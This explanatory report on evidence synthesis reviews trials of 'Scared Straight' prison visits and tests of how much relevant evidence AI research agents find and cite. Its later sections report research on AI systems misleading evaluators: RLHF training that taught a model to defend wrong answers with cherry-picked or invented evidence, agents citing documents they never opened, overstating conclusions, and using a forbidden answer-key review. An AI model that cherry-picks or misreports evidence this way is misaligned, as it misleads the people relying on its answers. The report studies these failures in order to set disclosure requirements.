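The film did not show how similar teenagers fared without a visit. When James Finckenauer tested the New Jersey programme in a trial, 41% of the teenagers who attended committed a new offence within six months, but only 11% of those in the comparison group did. The comparison group therefore had a "success rate" of 89% without a visit.

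Testimonials were misleading too. In an Illinois trial, the participants, parents and teachers surveyed unanimously supported the programme, but 17% of the teenagers who attended had further contact with the police, compared with 12% of those who did not. In California, participants showed better attitudes than the comparison group on all eight measures, but more of them were arrested. Teenagers may also improve for reasons unrelated to the programme. Both groups improved in a Kansas trial, and without a comparison group the improvement would have looked like an effect of the programme.

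Petrosino and colleagues excluded 25 reports from their review, at least 14 of which had no comparison group. An advocate could easily have compiled a long list of weaker studies like these.

### What the trials found

The Campbell team found nine randomised or nearly randomised trials, with a total of 946 participants. Seven reported how many teenagers in each group reoffended. An odds ratio above 1 means more of the programme group reoffended.

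| Trial | Offended: programme | Offended: comparison | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 (1.11 to 12.67) |
| Illinois, 1979 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 (0.61 to 3.77) |
| Michigan, 1979 | – | – | 1.05 (0.54 to 2.07) |
| Virginia, 1981 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 (0.44 to 2.66) |
| Texas, 1981 | 36% | 28% | 1.48 (0.57 to 3.83) |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 (1.65 to 18.02) |
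| California, 1983 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 (0.86 to 5.09) |

Only two of the seven results are statistically significant, but all seven are in the direction of harm. If the visits made no difference and each trial were equally likely to come out in either direction, the chance of all seven indicating harm would be 1 in 128. A random-effects analysis gave a pooled odds ratio of 1.72 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.62). If 30% of a group of teenagers would have offended without the visits, an odds ratio of 1.72 means that about 42% would offend with them.

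The New Jersey trial had the worst result, but three of the 11 agencies that referred teenagers did not assign them correctly. Without that trial, the odds ratio was 1.47 (1.03 to 2.11). The other two eligible trials lacked the figures needed for pooling, but neither found a benefit.

*Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021), a later review, was less negative. It analysed 13 studies published between 1967 and 1992. It included some non-randomised studies, took several results from each study, and counted attitudes and self-reported crime as well as official records. Effects were reported as standardised mean differences, with positive numbers favouring the programme. The overall effect was 0.10 (−0.04 to 0.24). The effect on delinquency alone was close to zero, at −0.02, while attitudes towards delinquency improved by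 0.46. On the same scale, the Campbell result would be about −0.30.

Van der Put's team also found better results in longer follow-ups, although the effect on delinquency after more than six months was still not significantly different from zero. Long follow-ups can lose many participants. The Virginia programme looked better at nine and twelve months than at six, but by twelve months it had lost 55% of its sample.

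The second review makes it less certain that prison visits increase crime, but neither review found that they reduce it. The California trial shows why the visits should be judged by whether they reduce arrests, not by whether they improve attitudes.

### Scattered reports and mismatched outcomes

Research on social programmes is harder to find than research on drugs. Petrosino had already searched 29 journals by hand and written to more than 200 researchers and 100 research centres for an earlier review of crime experiments. For the review of prison visits, the team added 14 databases covering fields from education to political science. They looked for any document on the visits, not just trials, and narrowed more than 500 records to 30 evaluations and then to nine eligible trials.

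Five of the nine were in government documents or dissertations. Pooling the table's results by the simple weighted average shows how much these mattered:

| Trials pooled | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two from journals and books | 2.94 | 1.44 to 6.00 |
| Five unpublished | 1.37 | 0.93 to 2.04 |
| All seven | 1.64 | 1.16 to 2.32 |

Reviewers who searched only journals and books would have greatly overstated the harm, because the published trials had more alarming results than the unpublished ones. Publication bias usually has the opposite effect and makes a treatment look better. The test on research into forest use showed that environmental reviewers have similar trouble with searches.

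Investigators also measured different outcomes across the trials, counting court petitions, police contacts or arrests, and followed the teenagers for between three months and two years. Some reported the average number of offences without a standard deviation, which a meta-analyst needs to calculate a trial's weight. Petrosino and colleagues retrieved two master's theses from university libraries to look for missing figures, but the theses didn't contain them.

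They had planned to analyse the share of teenagers who offended, the number and severity of their offences, and the time until the first one, each at several follow-up periods. But they could run only one meta-analysis, on the share who had offended by the first follow-up. This analysis also left out Virginia's more favourable later results.

The programmes ranged from a tour of a reformatory to 13 hours living as an inmate, but their results varied only slightly more than chance would explain (I² is about 29%). With only seven small trials, though, real differences between programmes could easily go undetected.

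New trials could settle some of this, but nobody has reported a randomised one since 1992. Petrosino and colleagues doubt that government agencies would pay for one, because many researchers and officials already think the programme is useless or harmful. Supporters can then point to the lack of new trials. Arnold Shapiro, who produced the original documentary, objects that the evidence is out of date and that the programmes have changed. The Campbell team found no sign of improvement over time, but the latest trial in their pooled analysis is from 1983, so they can't rule out that today's versions are better.

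### Pawson's objection: an average doesn't explain anything

Petrosino and colleagues could not tell why the visits might increase crime. Evaluators of a similar programme in Oklahoma argued that if a two-hour visit can't prevent bad behaviour, it is simplistic to assume that it can cause it. The 1967 Michigan programme had one of the worst results, although it was apparently just a tour with no talk by inmates, which counts against the theory that brutal talks backfire.

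The British sociologist Ray Pawson argued in the early 2000s that a programme's effects, unlike a drug's, depend on who the participants are and where they live, because it works by offering them resources or reasons to act differently. He thought that averaging over many sites hides this variation. He proposed realist synthesis, in which a reviewer works out how a programme is supposed to change behaviour and then looks for evidence on each step from any kind of study.

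A realist review of prison visits might start with three possibilities. The visit might frighten a teenager into behaving, make the inmates seem impressive, or introduce the teenager to more serious offenders in the same group. The reviewer would then look for evidence on when each happens, including interviews with participants and research on friendships between delinquents.

This could help someone design a better programme, but an official deciding whether to run the existing one still needs to know whether it does more good than harm on average. Explanations are also easy to invent once the results are known, and hard to test. Van der Put's team checked whether results depended on features such as confrontation, counselling or being locked in a cell. They found no significant differences, but had too little data to rule out an effect.

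Realist synthesis also makes selective citation easier. Realist reviewers choose sources for their relevance to a theory, and can revise the theory and the search as they go, so a reviewer attached to one explanation can keep finding support for it. Under reporting standards published in 2013, reviewers should explain how they searched and chose their sources. Readers can then question those choices, but this protects less well against selective citation than eligibility criteria fixed in advance.

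### Hammersley's objection: judgement can't be reduced to rules

In a 2001 article, Martyn Hammersley, a British sociologist of education, made the more basic objection that advocates of systematic reviews misunderstand what scholars do when they review research. He argued that assessing a study takes background knowledge and practical judgement that cannot be fully written down as rules. A good reviewer may also use one study to reinterpret another, rather than just add up findings. On this view, strict procedures can make a review look objective without improving it.

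Trained raters often disagree about risk of bias, which supports Hammersley on the first point. In a 2005 exchange with Hammersley, Iain Chalmers defended systematic reviews mainly on their practical record, pointing out that patients had been harmed when experts relied on unsystematic judgement. Oakley and her colleagues defended the EPPI Centre's work the same year.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Rules can't replace judgement, but they can make judgements easier to check. Petrosino and colleagues used judgement when they accepted only randomised or nearly randomised trials and analysed only the first follow-up. Because they listed the excluded studies and described the later results, a critic can dispute both decisions.

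Reviewers also have systematic methods for research that can't be averaged. In thematic synthesis, developed at the EPPI Centre, they code the findings of interview studies line by line, group the codes into themes, and work out what the themes imply for the review's question. In 2004 a team at the centre used interviews and similar studies to interpret trials of programmes that encourage children to eat fruit and vegetables. The children cared about taste and didn't see health as their responsibility. The reviewers could then check which programmes had taken these views into account. They couldn't have learned this from the trials' average effect.

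### Do officials act on reviews?

The first Campbell review of prison visits came out in 2002. The next year, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's schools to set up a programme to take at-risk students on tours of state prisons. The investigators who ran the 1979 Illinois trial had already written that anyone would be "ill advised" to recommend expanding such tours.

In January 2011 Shapiro launched a television series, *Beyond Scared Straight*. He told Youth Today (*New 'Scared Straight' Series Backs Discredited Strategy*, 2011) that judges wouldn't keep sending children if they weren't seeing results. He had not read any of the research. Before the first episode, several legislators had already asked one state's juvenile justice director about starting a programme.

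This time, two senior Justice Department officials cited the review in a newspaper article that discouraged funding for such programmes, and Maryland and California suspended theirs. The review was probably not the only reason. CBS News' *Md., Calif. Suspend 'scared Straight' Programs* reports that the department had warned the states they could lose federal money. California said it was checking that its programmes complied with a federal law that restricts contact between young offenders and adult inmates.

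Officials also quoted the evidence selectively. *Justice Department Discourages the Use of "Scared Straight" Programs* (2011), published by the department's juvenile justice office (OJJDP), states that the programmes increased crime by "up to 28 percent". An early version of the Campbell work had found increases of between 1 and 28 percentage points, and the office gave only the top of that range. Its advice was reasonable, but the figure would give readers an exaggerated idea of the harm. The White House faced a more serious accusation of selective quotation over its fact sheet on paracetamol.

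People who accept a review's general conclusion may still make an exception for a programme they know. Dan Macallair, a juvenile justice advocate in San Francisco, groaned when Youth Today told him about the new series, but said that conversations with local teenagers had led him to believe California's programme helped. In the 1983 trial of that programme, 81% of participants were arrested.

One case can't show how often reviews change policy. In 2014 Kathryn Oliver and colleagues reviewed 145 studies of what helps or hinders policymakers in using research, and found that common barriers included poor access to relevant research and a lack of time. Most of these studies relied on people's own accounts, which are a poor guide to what changed a decision. Counting citations in policy documents wouldn't show how often reviews change policy either, because officials can cite a review to support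 a decision they have already made.

Prison visits have continued. Eleven children aged 9 to 15 toured a prison in Athens, Georgia, in May 2026 as part of a monthly programme described in AJC's *Beyond the Bars* (2026). The newspaper says the programme "isn't Scared Straight", and the organisers offer families counselling and continuing support, which may help. But the only evidence the article reports is the children's comments and a fall in the city's crime that was part of a national decline.

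In July, Costa Rica's president, Laura Fernández, proposed using a new high-security prison to deter at-risk students. *¿La cárcel como lección?* (Montero Salazar, 2026) introduces a television report on what became of minors who had visited a Costa Rican prison 11 years earlier. Like the stories of the 17 teenagers in the original documentary, theirs can't show whether the visit helped without a similar group who never went.

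## How much of the relevant evidence do AI systems find and use?

AI research agents can answer a question such as whether prison visits deter teenagers, with citations, within minutes, but some cite only about a fifth of the papers that experts chose. Reviewers can also give an AI system their eligibility criteria and have it screen the records. In the best screening tests, AI systems keep more than 95% of the relevant studies.

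### Working to a reviewer's rules

The most impressive results come from otto-SR, a system that screens studies, extracts their data and rates their risk of bias. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, it uses models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and its developers had not released it publicly as of 2026. Christian Cao and colleagues tested it on 32,357 records from five reviews in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, first posted in 2025 and later revised. Otto-SR kept 96.7% of the studies the original reviewers included, while graduate-level researchers kept 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant records. The researchers' 81.7% is low but believable, since even the best of the people who rescreened Cochrane records for Sanghera's team did slightly worse.

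Cao's team then had otto-SR repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, involving 146,276 records. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. In the typical review, it wrongly excluded no eligible studies. The new data made the results of two reviews statistically significant and those of another no longer significant.

Two reviewers examined every discrepancy, and the new meta-analyses used otto-SR's decisions and data only after two people had verified them. The results therefore show what the system can do with human checkers, not on its own. Otto-SR was also updating the reviews as well as repeating them, so some of the 50 extra studies may have appeared after the original searches.

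Other models have screened less reliably. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reports that Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the relevant studies across five review projects when screening titles and abstracts, but Qwen 2.5 kept only 77% to 89%. The two models in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* kept 67.5% and 80% of the relevant studies, so the reviewers did not let either model reject records on its own.

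In at least one field, software engineering, newer models screen records for reviews little better than older ones. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on records from 24 reviews. They measured the correlation between each model's decisions and the reviewers', where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The average was 0.365, compared with 0.347 for seven older models, and the correlation varied more between reviews than between models. Six of the eight ran at a low reasoning setting, which may have lowered their scores, although the same team had earlier found that extra reasoning made a negligible difference.

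Better instructions helped more in Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, a test of 22 models with downloadable weights. Asking whether an abstract met the inclusion criteria, instead of just asking the model to classify it, raised the average score by 17.0%. Asking about the exclusion criteria as well raised it by 28.8%. (The score combines recall and precision but gives recall more weight.)

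Zabaleta and Lin also combined the votes of several models and reached 100% recall on their test set, which contained at most 52 relevant records. When they ran the same combination on 40,981 new records, it accepted 4,165, of which people judged 1,767 relevant. A random sample of 500 of the 36,816 rejected records contained two more relevant ones. At that rate (0.4%), the combination rejected about 147 relevant records in total, which would put its recall on the new records at about 92%. Because this estimate is based on only two missed records, the true figure could be anywhere from about 77% to 99%.

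### Searches written by AI

Before a system can screen papers, someone has to write the search that finds them. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini write the search in steps, much as a librarian would. The model splits the question into elements such as population and treatment, lists synonyms for the main concepts and combines them into a search.

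The team tested the method on 81 published reviews, using two descriptions of each review's question:

| Description given to the model | Average recall | Searches that found every study | Searches that found none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements that came with the dataset | 0.62 | 35 | 18 |
| A new statement of the aim, drawn from the review's title and abstract | 0.87 | 62 | 3 |

Even with the better description, 16 searches found only some of the studies, and their average recall was about one half. When the team replaced the description in three poor searches with one from the review's protocol, each search found every study.

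A real reviewer would have a harder task. The better descriptions came from finished reviews, whose authors already knew what they had found. The team also left out reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 records, and it focused on recall rather than precision.

Comparisons with human searchers depend on who the humans are. *PARIS* (2026) cites a test of another system, TrialMind, on 100 reviews. TrialMind's searches found 71% to 83% of the studies, while searches written by people found 14% to 23%. This human baseline is weak, since Bramer's searches of Embase and MEDLINE found 89% of the papers in the reviews he worked on.

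### Answering a question with citations

When someone simply asks a question, the system has to decide what counts as evidence and how much of it to mention. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put questions from 20 Cochrane reviews published in mid-2026 to three chatbots with web search. They asked for individual studies and told the chatbots not to use reviews. They posed each question as a patient, clinician or researcher, and asked each version four times.

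| Chatbot | Studies cited per answer | Share of Cochrane's included studies cited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8 | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 17.3% |

Much of the difference comes from how many studies each chatbot cited. Gemini cited few, but 69% of them were in the Cochrane reviews, the highest share of the three. "Researchers" received slightly more of the evidence than "patients" (42.8% compared with 36.1%). The chatbots cited partly different studies when asked the same question again. Together, the 720 answers included 74.2% of Cochrane's studies.

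The chatbots favoured large trials. Each doubling of a trial's size raised its odds of being cited by 50%, after adjustment for age, citation rate and free access. This preference may do some good, because large trials carry most of the weight in a meta-analysis and small early ones tend to exaggerate benefits. It does more harm on questions that only small trials have addressed.

Low recall alone doesn't show citation bias. Liu and colleagues did not examine whether the missing trials had less favourable results, so the omissions could have been haphazard. Chatbots could still plausibly pass on human bias. Earlier studies that Liu's team cites found that language models favour highly cited papers, and articles with significant results are cited more often than others. In Liu's own data, frequently cited trials were more likely to appear, but after the same adjustment the association could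 have been due to chance.

Liu's team used the ordinary chat mode, but tools designed for longer literature searches also missed most of the studies in two 2025 tests. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, ChatGPT's research agent found 11 of 23 relevant papers on dental implants. It took 19 minutes, while the two human reviewers took 13 and 15 hours. Lau and Golder (2025) found in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* that Elicit, a commercial research tool, recovered 39.5% of the studies in four reviews, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. But Elicit also found some included studies that the original searches had missed, so it could be useful as an extra source.

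Recall was lower still in *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven research agents the topics of 72 widely cited surveys about language models and compared the papers the agents found with those in the surveys. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.92% of the surveys' papers, and the worst found about 3%. In a further test, three current agents received a neutral description of each topic, and the best recall was 25.14%. Recall rose mainly because these agents listed more papers, and a smaller share of the papers they listed were in the surveys.

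Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, measured coverage of a subject instead of coverage of studies. They gave 16 agents 144 broad research tasks and checked each report for about 300 relationships between topics, taken from Wikipedia. Breadth is how many of the main directions a report covers, and depth is how far it follows each chain of related facts. For each task,

overall coverage = √(breadth × depth)

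so a report that is strong on only one of them gets a lower score. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 57.04%. A report could do well on this test and still cite only the trials that favoured one side, because the checklist contains facts about a topic and not the studies on a disputed question.

### The loss between finding and citing

An agent that omits a study may never have found it, or may have found it and left it out. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) separated these two cases. The researchers built a collection of 140,585 PubMed records and asked systems to reconstruct 86 published meta-analyses from it. The best retriever, a program that ranks records by likely relevance, placed 91.7% of the relevant articles in a pool of 200. On average, about 17 of the 200 articles in the pool were relevant.

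Three language models then read the titles and abstracts in each pool and wrote reports. Much of the evidence disappeared at this stage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reports were the most complete, and they listed an average of only 51.2% of the relevant articles. The researchers then made the task progressively easier for GPT-5.4:

| Articles given to GPT-5.4 | Share of relevant articles supplied | Share listed in the report |
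|---|---|---|
| The retriever's top 200 | 91.7% | 48.4% |
| 200 articles, with all the relevant ones first | 100% | 48.6% |
| Only the relevant articles | 100% | 48.0% |

GPT-5.4 had the original reviews' eligibility criteria and could list any number of articles. When every article it was given was relevant, it listed none in eight of the 86 reports, and the other 78 covered only about 53% of the relevant articles on average. Copying the first 12 articles from the lists that put the relevant ones first would have covered 74.4%.

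Better retrieval alone therefore can't fix these reports. One likely reason is that the models write reports of a customary length. They listed an average of 10 to 13 articles, while the typical meta-analysis had 19.5 to find. GPT-5.4 may also have rejected some articles because their abstracts didn't show that they met the criteria.

Agents that ran their own repeated searches listed even less of the relevant evidence, 30.3% for GPT-Researcher and 27.2% for Open Deep Research, partly because they saw fewer than 50 articles per task on average. GPT-Researcher's figure rose to 48.8% when Xie's team put the relevant articles at the top of its search results.

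These omissions may affect the answers. Xie and colleagues classed each conclusion as positive, negative or mixed, and the systems' reports matched the original meta-analysis in only 51% to 62% of cases, depending on the system. The test doesn't show how many of the mismatches missing articles caused.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss in answers to medical questions. Eighteen medical experts judged AI models' answers to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of medical exams. Each model received the 16 highest-ranked passages from a search, of which about 3.5 were relevant on average. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B cited 27.4%.

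A model doesn't need to cite two passages that make the same point, but GPT-4o also left out useful information. The retrieved passages supported 40.7% of the facts that the experts considered essential, while the passages GPT-4o cited supported 30.6%.

Answers were also less complete when GPT-4o left relevant evidence uncited. When it cited a passage supporting an essential fact, its answer included that fact 66.8% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the same questions without search. When the search found a supporting passage but GPT-4o didn't cite it, the answer included the fact 58.8% of the time, compared with 63.2% without search. Kim's team later improved the queries and filtered out irrelevant passages. This raised average accuracy over ordinary retrieval for all nine models they tried, but the two strongest did no better than they had without search.

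More recent models also discard useful papers. *Inspire* (2026) tests whether agents can find the earlier papers that a research problem built on. Claude Opus 5's ten highest-ranked papers included 21.5% of these earlier papers on average. Its searches found nothing relevant for 17.4% of the problems, and for the rest it dropped some of the relevant papers it had found. On a score that weights papers by relevance, Opus 5 kept about 59% of the credit available from the papers it had seen, and GPT-5.6 Sol kept about 50%.

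A model may also use only part of a study it has read. When Zabaleta and Lin gave models the full text of papers, the strongest recovered only 30% of the evaluation results and 25% of the limitations that human readers had recorded, although models gave the correct publication year up to 97% of the time. A report that includes a trial but omits its weaknesses could still mislead readers.

### Why the figures differ so much

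A screening system must decide on every record, while a model writing a report can leave out a study without giving a reason. Screening systems can also be instructed to keep doubtful records for a person to check. These differences probably explain much of the gap between otto-SR's 96.7% and the 48% in MetaSyn, but screening record by record doesn't guarantee high recall. Xie's team built a system that used GPT-5.4 to screen each title and abstract before writing, and it rejected about half of the relevant articles it had retrieved. Unlike otto-SR, it had to write its own detailed eligibility criteria from a short outline of the question.

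Results also depend on the model and its tools. Many of the figures come from models that have since been replaced, such as GPT-4o. Newer models have improved but still miss some of the evidence. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), where the task is to find papers that could inspire new research, the first 20 papers from Claude Fable 5.1 included 42% to 55% of the target papers, depending on the set-up. In DRBench Pro, Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.53% with its own web search and 47.94% with a search tool limited to Wikipedia. The Wikipedia set-up had an advantage because the checklist also came from Wikipedia.

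The newest screening test also had mixed results. In *ReviewPilot*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used three models, including GPT-6 Luna, to screen 5,614 records against experts' criteria. Their best score was 0.776 out of a possible 1, on the same records they had used to tune the system.

Tests can also make a system look worse than it is, because most of them treat the studies in a published review as the correct answer, and reviewers miss studies themselves. If otto-SR had been scored against the original 12 Cochrane reviews, at least 50 of the 114 eligible studies it found would have counted as mistakes, and its precision would have been 56% at best. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a small test in which the researchers' system found five of the seven studies in a published meta-analysis and added three others. After a closer comparison, with help from the meta-analysis's lead author,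 the researchers credited the system with six of the seven and judged only one of its eight choices irrelevant.

Even two competent review teams may choose different studies, as Useem's paired heart reviews showed. The problem is probably worse in TaxoBench, because broad surveys seldom have strict eligibility criteria, and another expert might have chosen many different papers. The agent's 21% recall there therefore doesn't mean that it missed 79% of the evidence on a well-defined question.

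Scores can also be too high if a system finds online the published review that serves as the answer key, as may have happened in the DeepEvidence test. The agents in TaxoBench retrieved the source survey in 119 of 504 runs. In 11 of its 240 answers, Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the Cochrane review that served as the answer key, despite the instruction not to use reviews. Liu and colleagues did not have the chatbots' full search histories, so they couldn't tell how often a chatbot had used a review without mentioning it.

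## What should an AI answer have to show about its coverage of the evidence?

Someone checking an AI answer will usually open a few of its links to see whether the sources exist and support the text. That check can't detect selective citation. An answer that recommends text-message reminders and cites only trials A and B, the two small favourable ones, would pass, because both trials exist and found what the answer reports. To notice that trials C and D are missing, the reader would have to do the literature search they had asked the AI system to do.

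### WebGPT and GopherCite

The developers of the first AI systems that cited web sources knew about this problem. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that browsed the web, collected passages and answered questions with references. Human raters compared pairs of answers, and the researchers steered the system towards the kind they preferred. The references spared raters from researching every question themselves. But the researchers admitted that their procedure rewarded the model for picking references that raters would find convincing, even if these didn't fairly reflect the evidence. They saw early signs of this, since WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question.

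DeepMind's GopherCite supported each answer with a word-for-word quotation. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) points out that a cited study can seem convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. An accurate quotation can also support a false answer. When the researchers asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

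Later research showed that training on human preferences can have the effect the WebGPT team feared. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model this way and gave people three minutes to judge each of its answers about a long passage. The evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after, although the model's accuracy had barely improved. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence.

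People with more time might be harder to fool. In the fact-checking experiment from *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who saw relevant extracts of the evidence relied on wrong AI advice no more than those who got no explanation. But the researchers warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, especially when the documents are long or complex.

Both the WebGPT and GopherCite teams suggested debate as a remedy, with one model looking for evidence against another's answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), using ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a clear gain but not far above the 50% expected from guessing.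 Accuracy did not improve with a single AI advocate instead of two opponents (51.3% before, 48.8% after), and debate helped only some AI judges.

This is a good reason to give readers the opposing case. But Carro and colleagues tested arguments, not literature searches, so we don't know whether an opposing model would find the trials an answer left out.

### Five studies out of twenty

Suppose 20 studies are eligible for a question, of which 12 favour the treatment and 8 don't. An AI answer cites five, all favourable. There are 15,504 ways to choose five studies from the 20, and 792 of them include only favourable studies, so random choice would produce an all-favourable list 5.1% of the time.

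That makes the answer suspicious, but one short list is weak evidence of bias. The result depends heavily on how many studies the answer cites:

| Studies cited, all favourable | Chance if the choice were random |
|---|---|
| 3 | 19% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 8 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.04% |

An evaluator would learn more from many answers than from one. Among 100 answers to questions like this one, each citing five studies, about five should cite only favourable studies by chance. If 30 did, the system would almost certainly be favouring positive results.

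The evaluator can calculate this only if they know about all 20 studies. Suppose the system discloses only 14 eligible studies, the 12 favourable ones and two others. The chance of an all-favourable list then appears to be 792/2,002, or about 40%, so the answer does not look biased. Because omitting unfavourable studies from the disclosed list of eligible studies can hide bias from the evaluator as well as the reader, someone has to check that list against an independent search.

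A good reviewer with room for only five studies would choose the largest or best run rather than pick at random, and these might all favour the treatment. The system could defend its list by showing that it had followed a rule unrelated to the results, such as citing the five largest trials. It should also mention that 8 of the 20 studies did not favour the treatment.

Selection can begin before an agent decides what to cite, because what it reads first affects what it looks for next. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave a public research agent the same documents in two orders, with either the supporting or the opposing ones first. They scored each document from −1 (strongly against a claim) to +1 (strongly for it). The average score of the first two documents the agent read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. The resulting reports could reflect a lopsided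 sample even if every citation in them was accurate.

Xiao and colleagues also developed a correction. It predicts the score of every available document, then adjusts the average using the documents the agent read and how likely the agent was to pick each one. This reduced the difference between the two orders to 0.07. But the correction needs the full set of documents and a log of the agent's selection probabilities, which someone using an ordinary chatbot doesn't have.

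### Requirements from review practice

Systematic reviewers already disclose much of what an evaluator would need. Developers could adapt at least six of the reviewers' practices for AI answers, although a system could follow any of them only superficially.

An AI answer could show that its question and eligibility criteria were fixed before the search. This would expose a system that narrows the question after seeing the results, for example by admitting only reminders sent within two days of the appointment after trial D gives a disappointing result. A system could cheat by writing the criteria after the search and presenting them as if they came first, but software outside the model's control could prevent that by recording when they were written. Even then, the model may already have met the main trials in its training data, just as human reviewers often know the literature before they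 write a protocol. Fixing the criteria adds at most a short paragraph and perhaps a question to the user. It is better suited to questions about whether a treatment works than to open-ended requests to explore a subject.

An AI answer would have to include a dated search log listing each query, where the system sent it, how many results came back and which pages the system opened. The log would expose one-sided queries, such as "benefits of appointment reminders", and citations of pages the system never opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked almost entirely from the short extracts in its search results. Automatic logging takes almost no extra work and is more reliable than asking the model afterwards what it did. Few users would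 read the log, but an auditor could use it to check the search. A system could still run balanced queries for show and ignore what they return.

An AI answer should come with a list of the studies it excluded and the reason for each. In the example of 20 studies, the list would cover the 15 that the answer didn't cite. This is probably the most useful requirement, because GPT-5.4 left out about half of the eligible articles in the MetaSyn test even when it was given only eligible articles. PRISMA doesn't require reasons for the 138 records rejected at screening in the dental review, but a machine could write them quickly. At 20 words each, they would total 2,760 words, so they belong in an attachment. A system could give vague reasons such as "not relevant", or reject unfavourable studies for faults that it overlooks in favourable ones. An evaluator can catch this double standard by applying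 the same reasons to the studies that the answer cites.

*An estimate of missed studies* would let readers see that the 20 studies might be only half of those that exist. A system could make this estimate misleadingly low by comparing two nearly identical searches, so a reliable estimate requires at least one more search of a different kind.

An independent second search would find studies that the first search missed because of its wording or choice of database. Running the same model twice technically meets this requirement, but both runs will probably use similar terms and favour the same kinds of study, such as large trials. A different model searching other databases would be a better check, especially if instructed to look for evidence against the first answer. This roughly doubles the work of searching, and a person or model then has to decide which of the extra studies are eligible.

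An AI answer could be required to rate the certainty of its conclusions, which would expose a confident conclusion based on a few small or badly run trials. The easiest way to evade this requirement is to label everything "low certainty", which protects the developer but gives the reader no useful information. An evaluator could check whether conclusions rated "high" hold up more often than those rated "low" when new trials appear. Honest ratings are hard to produce because the system has to assess the risk of bias in every study, a task on which even trained people often disagree.

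Developers can't reasonably provide all six for every routine question, such as one about a headache. The log and the list of exclusions would be the best to start with, because they take little work to produce and outsiders can check them. The second search and the certainty rating make more sense when someone will base a treatment or a policy on the answer. As with PRISMA, complete reporting wouldn't prove that the work was good, so someone would also have to audit a sample of answers.

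### When a good review already exists

Most people who ask whether appointment reminders work don't want a list of 20 studies. If a sound and recent systematic review exists, an AI can base a short answer on it: "A review of four trials, last searched in March, found that reminders may slightly reduce missed appointments, but the trials are also compatible with no effect." Such a summary is more useful than five hand-picked trials, and readers can look up the search and the exclusions in the review. The answer should also mention any later large trial and any other good review that disagrees.

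Access to a review helps AI systems, but they don't use it reliably. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, asked AI systems questions from 268 recent Cochrane reviews. They broke each answer into single facts and compared these with the review. An answer would score 1 if it covered all of the review's conclusions and included nothing the review didn't support. OpenAI's o3 research agent scored 0.508 when it could reach the review and 0.337 when the researchers blocked access to it. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 with the review blocked.

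Products that people already use for health questions also did poorly, although they could access the reviews. Google's AI Overview contradicted the review on at least one fact in 56.3% of its answers, and OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, did so in 50.8%. An AI model labelled the facts, and it agreed with medical experts only moderately (kappa 0.51), about as well as the experts agreed with each other. An answer can contradict a review without being wrong if it draws on newer trials, but all the reviews came out in 2025, so newer trials are unlikely to explain contradictions in half the answers.

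Jung and colleagues also examined 20 logs of agents' work and found synthesis errors in 18, such as overstating evidence that the review called very uncertain. A simple precaution would be to quote the review's conclusion next to the system's summary so readers can compare them.

### Why coverage isn't enough

A system could cite all 20 studies and still draw a conclusion they don't support. Singha Roy and colleagues call one form of this "smoothing", which means turning mixed or limited evidence into a conclusion that is too strong or too broad. In one report, a system claimed that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem, but according to the sources, the technique only reduces it.

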